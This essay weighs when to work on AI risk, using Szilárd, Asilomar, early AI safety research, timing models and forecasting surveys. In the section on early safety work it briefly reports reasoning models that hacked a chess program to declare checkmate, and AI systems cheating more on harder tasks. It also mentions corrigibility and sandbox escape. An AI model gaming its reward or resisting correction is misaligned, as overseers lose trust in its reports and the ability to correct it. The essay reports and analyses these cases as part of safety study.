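In a few cases, people have prepared for a dangerous technology before it existed, or just as it appeared. In 2015 Katja Grace studied two of these cases for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk. MIRI would presumably have welcomed evidence that early work pays off, which makes her lukewarm findings more believable.

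Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, is the best example of foresight. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, five years before the discovery of fission and twelve before the atomic bomb (Bernstein, *Leo Szilard*, 1987). Grace concluded that he correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible, that it could power a bomb thousands of times stronger than existing ones, and that such bombs could matter in the conflict with Germany (summarised in MIRI, *New report*, 2015).

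Szilárd's early actions were much less successful than his predictions. In 1934 he secretly patented the chain reaction, perhaps to keep it secret or to interest the military, but the patent did neither. The Nuclear Museum notes that parts of it were also wrong. His later efforts did more. He got physicists to stop publishing sensitive results, until the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to hold back a paper and several governments started nuclear weapons programmes. Szilárd probably slowed the German project a little, but it was so far behind for other reasons that this may not have mattered.

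In 1939 Leó Szilárd and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. Their warning led to a government committee, though Grace doubts that the committee caused the American programme to speed up later. Szilárd later helped build the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, and he publicly opposed using the bomb in war.

Szilárd's attempt eleven years before the atomic bomb failed, while his efforts about six years before it, when physicists knew about fission, had some effect. This fits the claim that later workers know more. But in 1939 he was one of very few people who had already spent years thinking about chain reactions, which is probably why he moved so quickly. If he had spent those years on an unrelated problem, he might not have been ready.

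The Asilomar conference is better evidence for waiting. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the combined DNA back into the bacteria, but dropped the plan after it alarmed another scientist. In 1973 a new method made such "recombinant DNA" easy to produce. In July 1974 scientists called for a voluntary moratorium on some experiments. In February 1975, less than two years after the new method appeared, they met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety guidelines.

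Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, compared this with preparing for AI and found quite a lot in common. The risk was fairly new and hard to reason about, there was little chance to learn from mistakes, and most of the precautions were useful only if the danger was real. But she found no sign that the scientists were trying to prevent anything more than fifteen years away. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, said they spent little time even on dangers five years off. Nor did Grace find that anyone had foreseen the technology and prepared for it, so the field had responded to a frightening new risk with almost no earlier work to build on.

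The conference's success is hard to judge because the dangers turned out to be close to non-existent. The guidelines might not have worked against a severe one. Grace gives the example of organisms that escape from a laboratory once a month. If precautions halve the number of escapes, they halve the harm from a mild stomach bug, but they delay the escape of a germ that destroys civilisation by only about a month. One precaution was a disabled strain of *E. coli* that scientists thought couldn't survive outside the laboratory, but it was tougher than they believed.

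The danger people feared before Asilomar never came, but some of the work was still worth doing. Its most lasting benefits were to biological safety more broadly. Researchers from other fields had been handling microbes carelessly, and Asilomar made them learn basic laboratory safety. It also shaped the biosafety levels used to classify risky laboratory experiments, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Fifty years later, scientists at an anniversary summit proposed a parallel set of levels for releasing synthetic organisms into soil and water, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

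AI companies would find it hard to copy Asilomar's speed. In 1975 everyone obeyed a moratorium that nobody enforced, but it is hard to imagine the leading AI companies doing the same. According to Grace, the astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary agreement was easier then because the field was small, and that competition and commercial pressure would get in the way today. AI companies may therefore need rules and institutions that take much longer to build.

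Two cases prove very little. Ord (2022), who has also drawn lessons from the atomic bomb for newer technologies, warns that its development could have gone differently if history had run again. He suggests treating it as an account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land. Asilomar deserves about as much weight.

### Which early AI safety work lasted

AI safety research from before 2017 is a more direct test. Hardly anyone then expected large language models to lead the field, so researchers were preparing for systems quite different from the ones that followed.

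*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and five colleagues, is still relevant. It used a cleaning robot to illustrate five ways in which AI systems could go wrong. One is *reward hacking*, in which a system gets its reward without doing what the designers wanted, as the tomato-watering system did with its bucket. Today's leading models are very different from cleaning robots, but they also hack their rewards. 80,000 Hours describes reasoning models that were told to win at chess and hacked the program to declare checkmate. It also reports METR's finding that AI systems cheat more often on harder tasks.

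Another of the five problems, *safe exploration*, is how a robot can try new actions without breaking anything. It has become less central because many models now learn mostly from text and practise inside software, although agents that act on real websites may make it more important again.

One early method remained useful after the kind of AI it was meant for changed completely. In June 2017, just after the period in question, Amodei, Paul Christiano and others published a way of training AI from people's judgments about which of two behaviours was better. They tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Developers later applied it to language models by having people rate the models' answers, and it became a standard part of training chatbots. This was a mixed success for safety, because the method also made chatbots good enough to sell.

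MIRI's own mathematical research has been used much less. Its researchers mostly imagined AI as a program whose reasoning its designers could describe precisely and prove theorems about. They studied how such a program could trust a more capable successor it had designed, given the limits on what a logical system can prove about itself. They also developed a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Developers don't build today's models that way and don't use these results. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of technical research.

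Early work sometimes raised questions that outlasted its proposed answers. In 2015, MIRI researchers and a colleague introduced the term *corrigibility* for an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. They also tried out some formulas for it and showed that none fully worked. Researchers still use the term and study the problem, but they have largely given up on the formulas.

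The most famous early scenario is also dated. In the paperclip story, a factory owner receives a finished superintelligence and types in "maximize paperclip production", and it turns the world into paperclips. Garfinkel objected in 2018 that a machine learning system acquires its aims and abilities together during training. He added that AI can learn things people can't state precisely, such as how to recognise a face. Current models can infer that nobody wants the world turned into paperclips, though they may not act on it.

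In all these cases, people were better at predicting problems than at solving them in advance. Szilárd foresaw the bomb and filed a useless patent. AI safety researchers foresaw reward hacking, and developers are still struggling with it. People had worried about AI escaping from a sealed computer since the early 2000s, and OpenAI still built insecure sandboxes in 2026. So the claim that early work becomes obsolete is about half right. It is a good reason not to spend decades perfecting a technical fix for a system nobody has seen, but not to stop looking for problems.

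Early work also affects who is available to do the research later. Amodei now runs Anthropic, and Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems* with him, leads research there on how models work. Without the early field, companies would probably have fewer people able to do this research today. But concern about safety also helped to inspire the founding of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which are now racing each other. Szilárd's warnings similarly helped to draw the American government into nuclear weapons. Doing nothing would have avoided the risk of these side effects.

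LeCun thinks that making language models bigger will never produce human-level AI, and Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes his call for systems that are safe by design, "not by fine-tuning". If he is right about the next design, defences against jailbreaks and methods for reading a model's written reasoning might be worth very little. Cybersecurity, independent testing and rules about reporting accidents should still help, much as laboratory safety did after Asilomar.

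Some of the work that now looks obsolete could become relevant again. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun describes AI that starts with a target state, uses a model of the world to predict the results of its actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the target. Such a system is much closer than a chatbot to what Bostrom and MIRI were worried about, because a system that searches hard for ways to satisfy an objective could find one its designers had overlooked.

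### What else the effort could do

The case for waiting also depends on there being other problems worth working on now, because without them even a small chance that early AI work matters might be reason enough to try it. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that malaria nets save a life for very roughly $5,000, so $1 million saves about 200 people. With 8 billion people alive, $1 million spent on AI risk would have to lower the chance of human extinction by 1 in 40 million to save as many on average.

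Suppose the AI safety field spends $6 billion over ten years and, if its work is still relevant when transformative AI arrives, lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. (Both figures are guesses.) Each $1 million then lowers the risk by 1 in 600,000. If there is a 90% chance that all of the work becomes obsolete, the average reduction falls to 1 in 6 million, which is still nearly seven times as valuable as spending the same money on malaria nets. If the chance is 99%, the reduction falls to 1 in 60 million, and the nets do more good. Early work could therefore be reasonable even for someone who thinks most of it will be wasted, but not for someone who thinks practically all of it will be.

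The size of the risk matters even more than timing. On Ng's figure of 1 in 10 million, eliminating the risk would save 800 people on average, which malaria nets could do for about $4 million. On Carlsmith's original 5%, it would save 400 million. No plausible argument about timing makes that much difference. These figures also leave out future generations, and anyone who cares about them as much as about people alive now would have a much stronger reason to prevent extinction.

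The strongest argument for working on the other problems is that the chance to help is lost if we wait. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, and work that starts in 2046 will not save the people who die before then. Factory farming is similar. People already slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them raised in industrial conditions, and fish farming is also large. How factory farming compares with AI risk depends mainly on how much animals matter, which no forecast of AI progress will help us decide. Nuclear war could happen in any year, so a safer arsenal in 2030 is worth more than the same improvement in 2050.

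Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Ng warned the Senate that leaders have limited attention, and in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat* he complained that fear of "evil killer AI" was leading policymakers to spend resources on a phantom instead of worrying about lost jobs. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that a constant focus on the end of the world has made AI's existing harms worse. In Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, the machine learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan doesn't mind people discussing superintelligence as science fiction, but thinks it very harmful when it becomes the dominant subject.

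The complaint is plausible because politicians have limited time, but none of these critics measures how much attention the topic has displaced. The complaint is also about what governments and newspapers should discuss, and research on problems such as reward hacking takes up very little of politicians' time. Some of what Ng wants for present harms, such as making large AI companies reveal more about their products, would also help with the larger dangers.

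The choice between working on AI and working on other problems is least stark for pandemics. Better masks, cleaner indoor air and early detection of new diseases would protect people from a natural virus, a laboratory leak or a pathogen designed with AI. They would help regardless of which kind of AI arrives or when. Someone who expects slow AI progress could spend twenty years working on these defenses and also lower one of the main risks from AI.

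## How the value of work today depends on when advanced AI arrives

Someone who works on pandemics until 2046 and then moves to AI gives up whatever twenty extra years of AI work would have achieved. That could be a great deal or almost nothing, depending on when transformative AI arrives, what the work would have been, and how many other people would have done it anyway. Two researchers at Oxford analyzed these factors in 2014 and 2015, when most experts thought human-level AI was decades away.

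### One reason to wait and four to start early

Philosopher Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) describes five ways in which timing affects the value of work. He published it for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford.

The reason to wait is *nearsightedness*. The further off a danger is, the less clearly people can see what it will be like and what would help. Ord imagines a woman who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe. She might then learn that AI was not the biggest danger, that she had picked the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have solved it without her, or that regulation mattered more. Her choice was not foolish, but the same work would probably have achieved more later. Ord found it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value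 of the same research done later.

The other four considerations favour starting early:

- *Course setting* is finding out that a field is heading the wrong way and turning it round. A field that discovers after two years that it is training the wrong specialists wastes ten years less than one that discovers it after twelve.
- *Self-improvement* is anything that makes a person or organisation permanently better at the work, such as a degree, political influence or good management. In a forty-year career, a two-year degree at the start pays off for 38 years, and the same degree after thirty years pays off for eight.
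- *Growth* is using labour now to get more labour later. Money invested at 3% above inflation doubles in about 23 years. Recruiting can grow much faster, and Ord thought an early hour of it could very well produce a hundred hours of later work. It slows down once the most easily interested people have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or collapse.
- *Serial depth* is the number of stages that have to follow one another. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. If research on a danger has many such stages, somebody has to begin early.

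Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. He recommended spending the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most research on specific dangers to later decades. He made an exception for research that serves those purposes, for example by showing whether a danger is credible or by giving the field enough academic standing to attract other researchers. He guessed that an hour spent on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much if done early.

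This advice depends on when advanced AI arrives. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. On those dates, someone who followed his advice would still have most of the specialist research ahead of them in 2026, but on the AI Futures Project's dates they would have hardly any time left to do it.

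### Why an hour counts for more if AI comes soon

Ord's colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted most of this but thought it left out a reason to do research early. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) pointed out that nobody knew when AI would arrive. Generations of researchers could work on the risk if AI arrived in sixty years, but only the few people already around could help if it arrived in fifteen, so each of them would supply a much larger share of the total effort.

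His argument requires diminishing returns, meaning that an extra hour achieves less when people have already put in more hours. In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt explains why this is a sensible assumption for research. He imagines a problem that people solve once their total work reaches some threshold, and not before. They don't know the threshold even to the nearest factor of ten. A simple way to express that ignorance is to treat every doubling of effort, between some minimum *x* and some maximum *y*, as equally likely to bring success. The chance of having solved the problem by the time total work reaches *z* is then

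ln(*z*/*x*) ÷ ln(*y*/*x*)

and one more unit of work raises that chance by

1 ÷ (*z* × ln(*y*/*x*))

If the threshold is somewhere between 1,000 and 1 million person-years, each doubling of the total work adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success. But each doubling takes more work than the last, so an extra person-year adds less as the total grows. It adds about 1 in 69,000 when the total is 10,000 person-years, and about 1 in 690,000 when the total is 100,000.

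The value of an hour of work depends on the total hours people will have worked by the time they need the solution. If they need it in 2036, an hour in 2026 and an hour in 2035 each add one hour to that total. The extra hour makes a difference only if everyone else's work would have fallen just short, which becomes less likely as the total grows.

Other ways of representing ignorance give the same 1/*z* pattern, but it fails for tasks whose size people can estimate. For example, people know to within a factor of ten what it would cost to give every child a laptop. A problem may also have a slow, reliable solution known to take 100,000 person-years, in which case the value of extra work jumps as the total approaches that figure. Research into how to control a new kind of AI seems closer to a task of unknown size, while inspecting every large data centre is probably closer to one whose size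 people can estimate.

In the 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt compares work for AI that comes "soon", within 20 years, with work for AI that comes "later", in 20 to 70 years. The relative value of an extra unit of work is

v(soon) / v(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

*p* is the probability of each case. The *n* terms allow for nearsightedness by measuring how relevant today's work will be when AI arrives. The *r* terms are the total resources people will have spent by then. The "later" total is in the numerator because each extra unit is less valuable when the total is larger.

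He asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate these ratios. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. They thought AI was less than a quarter as likely to come soon as later, but by their estimates, work aimed at the early case was worth about three times as much as work aimed at the later one.

That result is fragile because only eight people estimated the probabilities, only five estimated each of the other ratios, and their answers differed widely. The result ranges from 0.12, using the lowest answers, to 153, using the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that the field might be putting too little into the early case.

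The probabilities have shifted in his favor since then. A ratio of 0.22 implies an 18% chance that AI comes by 2035, assuming it comes by 2085, and few forecasters today would give a probability that low. If the two periods were equally likely and nothing else had changed, early work would be worth 15 times as much. But many more people now work on AI that might arrive soon, so each newcomer adds less.

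The same reasoning applies to choosing between dangers. Terrorists might be able to make an engineered virus within a few years, so only people working today can prepare for that. If a danger depends on a technology that nobody will have before 2080, later workers can deal with it, and they will know more about it. Cotton-Barratt adds a smaller consideration, which is that some other disaster might strike before a late danger arrives and make the preparations useless. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, that would reduce the value of preparing for something thirty years away by only about 3%.

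He also suspected that people avoid preparing for advanced AI to arrive early because they hate looking silly. Twenty years spent preparing for something with a 1% chance of happening will look wasted 99 times out of 100, even if preparing was the right decision.

### An illustrative calculation for three dates

A simple example shows how large the effect could be. Its inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration. People have done 5,000 person-years of work on AI risk so far, 1,100 people work on it now, and their number grows continuously at 20% a year. An extra hour is useful whichever date turns out to be right, and its effect is proportional to one over the total work done by arrival. After *T* years, that total is

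5,000 + 1,100 × (*e*^(0.2*T*) − 1) ÷ 0.2

The table gives the results, with a version in which the workforce never grows.

| Arrival | Total person-years, 20% growth | Value of an hour today | Total person-years, no growth | Value of an hour today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 3 years | 9,500 | 1 | 8,300 | 1 |
| In 10 years | 40,000 | about 1/4 | 16,000 | about 1/2 |
| In 30 years | 2.2 million | about 1/230 | 38,000 | about 1/5 |

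Assuming growth, an hour of work today does about 230 times as much good if transformative AI arrives in three years as if it arrives in thirty. *Leverage* is the field's term for how much good a given effort does if AI arrives on a particular date.

Someone who is unsure when advanced AI will arrive has to weight the value of work in each case by the probability of that case. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance it arrives in three years, a 40% chance it arrives in ten, and a 40% chance it arrives in thirty. Then about two thirds of the expected value of an hour of work today comes from the three-year case, nearly all the rest comes from the ten-year case, and less than 1% comes from the thirty-year case. Even if they are 99% sure that AI is thirty years away and give a 1% chance to three years, about 70% of the expected value comes from the three-year case.

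This suggests that uncertainty about a slow forecast matters much more than the forecast itself, but the conclusion depends heavily on growth. Without growth, the early case supplies only about 4% of the value for the person who is 99% sure of the slow forecast. In the other example, where the three dates have chances of 20%, 40% and 40%, they supply 40%, 42% and 18% of the value.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year, so growth of 20% is within the past range. But thirty years of growth at that rate would produce a workforce of about 440,000, more than fifty times the staff of the World Health Organization. If growth stopped after ten years, the total after thirty would be about 200,000 person-years, and an hour of work today would be worth 21 times less if AI arrives in thirty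 years than if it arrives in three, instead of 230 times less. The size of the current workforce matters less. Starting from 3,000 people, which is closer to 80,000 Hours' count, changes the factors from 4 and 230 to about 6 and 350.

AI systems will also do some of the work. If they made every safety researcher ten times as productive in the last year before advanced AI arrives, the total for arrival in three years would rise from 9,500 to about 26,000, and an hour of human work today would be worth nearly two thirds less. The totals for later dates would rise by similar proportions, so the comparison between dates would hardly change. People who expect AI to do most of the safety research therefore have a reason to value today's research less, even if they expect advanced AI very soon.

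The arrival date also changes the comparison with malaria nets. On the earlier guess that $6 billion spent on AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, $1 million saves about 13,000 people alive today on average, compared with 200 for nets. If that guess is right for arrival in ten years, $1 million saves about 56,000 people if AI arrives in three years and about 240 if it arrives in thirty. At thirty years, AI safety and nets save roughly the same number of people, and a tenfold penalty for nearsightedness would put nets well ahead. But if the field stops growing after ten years, the thirty-year figure is about 2,600, and nets are ahead only if the penalty is more than tenfold.

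### Founding a field and working in sequence

The calculation assumes that each hour of work simply adds to the total, although some work also makes the total grow faster. Cotton-Barratt built another model for this, in which growth comes entirely from earlier work. In that model, if the work done so far increases by 1%, the total stays permanently 1% higher than it would have been, because the extra work attracts people who then attract others.

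In the example, one extra person-year today adds 0.02% to the 5,000 done so far. If existing work leads to more work in this way, that person-year also raises the eventual total by 0.02%, whether the total is 9,500 or 2.2 million. The chance of success depends on proportional increases, so the extra person-year is worth the same whenever advanced AI arrives. Arrival in three years, which has a 20% probability, then accounts for 20% of the person-year's expected value instead of two thirds.

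In this growth model, the relative value of work aimed at the early case and work aimed at the late case depends only on how probable each case is and how much work people have already done on it. The median estimates were that the early case is 0.22 times as probable as the late case and that the late case has received three times as much work. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on the late case is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to be somewhere between his two models, because most research attracts some further work but a field doesn't grow exponentially forever.

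Recruiting and teaching are the clearest examples of work whose effects take time to multiply. Suppose an hour of recruiting leads to no useful research within three years, ten hours of it within ten years, and a hundred hours within thirty. With the same totals and probabilities as before, that hour is worth almost four times as much as an hour of research. About 85% of its value comes from the case where advanced AI arrives in ten years, because ten hours added to a total of 40,000 count for more than a hundred added to 2.2 million. So the arrival date that gives a person the most leverage depends on the kind of work they do, and for someone who builds up a field it may well not be the earliest date.

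An hour of work can have effects much larger than its share of the total, as some of Ord's examples in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) show. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. In 2009 Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared that AI might arrive too soon for it to matter, but people working on those risks now tell him that it inspired them. These are successes picked by someone involved in them, and many other movements and books achieve little.

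The pile of hours is also a poor model of tasks that people must do in sequence. If a way of verifying an AI treaty needs five stages of two years each, it takes ten years, and hiring ten times as many people won't get it done in one. Work that starts now finishes in 2036, which is too late to help if AI arrives in three years and just in time if it arrives in ten. If AI arrives in thirty years, the work could start as late as 2046. Starting promptly therefore matters most if AI arrives at an intermediate date.

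Some problems might have a much longer sequence of stages. If making AI safe requires philosophers to settle questions that need a century of argument, thirty years is too short and the work should have started long ago. Trying the early stages is one of the few ways to find out how many there are, so a little early research could be useful even to people who intend to do most of it later.

Donors have more freedom over timing than researchers, who can't save their working hours for later. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled when AI safety funders as a group should spend their money. They tentatively recommended spending at least 5% of the funders' capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%, at a time when the actual rate was at most 3%. In most cases, their best schedule was only 5–15% better than spending just the investment income.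 In a different model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate never exceeded 5% a year, even with an early arrival date. These results differ enough that donors shouldn't put much trust in either model's exact rate.

### What one safer century is worth

Counting future generations seems to make even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction enormously valuable. David Thorstad, the critic of the power-seeking theorems, argues that it often doesn't. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, begins with a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and he develops the argument in *High risk, low reward* (2023). In the model, every century of human existence has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future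 is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth almost a thousand.

Suppose people now cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without affecting later centuries. They raise the chance of surviving this century by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which is this century plus the expected value of those that follow. The benefit is therefore

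*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

Because the level of risk cancels out, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is high or low, and eliminating it is worth only one century. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% does no more good than halving it from 2% to 1%, because the people saved in the more dangerous world can expect a much shorter future. A higher estimate of the risk lowers the benefit of each percentage point removed, from half a century when the risk is 2% to a twentieth of a century when it is 20%.

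Thorstad changes some of the assumptions and gets similar results. If each century is better than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth for one century is still worth only half as much as the present century. If all centuries are equally valuable, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth about 0.56 times as much as the present century.

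This objection is strong against the claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value, but much weaker against working to prevent it. A twentieth of a century for 8 billion people is 40 billion years of life. If $6 billion reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each year of life would cost 15 cents. Malaria nets cost about $80 per year of life, if each person they save lives another sixty years. The model therefore implies that work on AI risk is far more cost-effective than nets, unless the money reduces the risk by far less than guessed.

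### One dangerous passage or many dangerous centuries

The risk cancels out because the model assumes the same risk in every century. A transition risk doesn't repeat, so if the world is much safer afterwards, getting through it gives people a long future.

Thorstad studies this possibility under the name of the "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. The risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

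*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *V*safe

where *V*safe is the value of the future after the danger has fallen. The part before the plus sign can never exceed *f* centuries. The rest of the formula multiplies three things: the extra chance of surviving this century, the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous ones, and the value of the safe future.

The table shows the value, in centuries, of a 10% cut in this century's risk when the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period. Thorstad gives the values for dangerous periods of two centuries or more, and the one-century values follow from his formula.

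| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

A one-off transition belongs in the one-century column, where a higher risk makes prevention more valuable, as people usually assume. Carlsmith's original figures imply a 7.9% risk of catastrophe once power-seeking AI becomes feasible. If the risk afterwards is 0.1% a century, cutting the 7.9% risk by a tenth is worth about eight centuries. Doubling the transition risk would double the value of the same proportional cut.

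A long dangerous period removes this benefit, as Thorstad shows with a comparison. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend has a 64% chance of reaching Monday. If they would then have a long and happy life, they should put a lot of effort into surviving Saturday. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do on Saturday, so they have more reason to enjoy the day than to work at surviving it.

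Avoiding Thorstad's result therefore requires a short transition and a world that is very safe afterwards, from other threats as well as from AI. If the transition went well but engineered viruses and wars still carried a 10% risk every century, cutting the transition risk from 20% to 18% would be worth only a fifth of a century.

Thorstad doubts that the world will become so safe. Humanity might grow wiser, for instance if countries acted together, but he reckons this would increase large countries' reason to prevent extinction by no more than about twenty times, because they already have a good share of the world's people. Leopold Aschenbrenner uses an economic model to argue that richer societies will spend more on safety until the risk almost disappears. Thorstad objects that the danger in this model comes from consumption, whereas the dangers people fear most come from new technology.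 Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that can push asteroids away from the Earth can also push them towards it. Settling space would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but a superintelligent machine that controlled the Earth could probably overpower a few colonists on Mars.

He leaves aside the argument that matters most for AI, that AI itself might end the dangerous period. Well-behaved AI systems might detect new diseases early, help rival countries enforce agreements, and make it much harder for a small group to build a terrible weapon. Nobody knows whether they could bring the total risk down to 0.1% a century and keep it there. A central authority that used AI to control every danger might achieve this, but people might then be unable to remove that authority.

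Slower AI progress could spread the same total risk over more centuries, or it could expose humanity to a high risk in each of them. If a total risk of 20% is spread evenly over five centuries, each century carries a risk of about 4.4%, and humanity still has an 80% chance of reaching the safe period. If each century instead carries a risk of 20%, that chance falls to 33%. By Thorstad's reasoning, someone who expects AI to threaten human control in every century for the next thousand years therefore has less reason to prevent a catastrophe in this century than someone who expects a single dangerous decade.

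## What people who expect slow progress conclude about the risk

People who expect slow progress worry somewhat less about AI, as we would expect if slower progress made it much safer. But two long studies by the Forecasting Research Institute suggest that worried and unworried people disagree more about what will happen after powerful AI arrives than about when it will arrive. People who doubt a rapid transformation also disagree widely about what to do. Some want governments to act now, and one has co-founded a company to automate work sooner.

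### The 2022 tournament

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and half were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their answers. Forecasts about 2100 couldn't be checked in 2022, so the institute gave prizes for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

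Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The question counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

The groups were much closer on whether AI would become very capable. Forecasters in the tournament estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by a given date. In a companion article, Hadshar gives the median chances by 2100 as 75% among superforecasters and 87% among AI experts, though only five AI experts answered. By 2050 the figures were 20.5% and 46%. Superforecasters did expect slower progress, but a modest difference in dates can't explain why their estimate of extinction risk was only about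 an eighth of the AI experts' estimate.

A survey after the tournament allows a more direct check, because respondents were asked to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The table gives their median answers.

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

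Even when superforecasters assumed AGI would arrive by 2070, their risk estimate was half of what experts gave without that assumption. Superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, and AI experts put it at 20%. If the superforecasters had adopted the experts' 20% and changed nothing else, their overall risk estimate would have risen from 0.225% to only about 0.29%. This calculation is rough because medians can't be combined exactly, but the difference in timelines leaves most of the gap between the two groups' risk estimates unexplained.

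Allowing an extra century after AGI arrives makes a bigger difference, tripling the superforecasters' estimate but raising the experts' by only a sixth. This suggests that superforecasters expected any disaster to take longer than the experts did. However, the follow-up question did not say that AI had to cause the extinction, and superforecasters already put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%. If they read the question literally, the assumption that AGI would arrive early barely changed their answer.

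The most useful result for someone choosing a problem is how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. They thought AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction, and they may also have thought it was short of funding. When they divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on these risks, their final answers gave nuclear weapons the largest share and AI the second largest.

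That was in 2022, when fewer people worked on AI risk, so it doesn't settle where an extra researcher should go today. The choices were also all existential risks, which left out causes such as malaria nets. But it shows that a person can believe AI will probably not cause extinction this century, expect it to arrive fairly late, and still want more people working on AI risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* adds a reason to doubt that views about AI progress explain much of the disagreement about risk. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological dangers, and the speed of AI can't explain why someone worries more about nuclear war. Some people seem to find the world more fragile than others do. Recruitment may also have affected the estimates, since about 42% of the experts had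 attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The very small percentages may also be unreliable. In a separate survey, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of percentages. Superforecasters are more used to small probabilities and were probably less affected, but the difference between 0.38% and, say, 0.2% still doesn't deserve much weight.

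### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Few participants in the tournament changed their minds, so the institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 to try to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which had eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI. The concerned participants were AI experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

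The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though several people attributed their change to outside events such as policymakers' growing interest. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so their disagreement probably didn't come from a misunderstanding.

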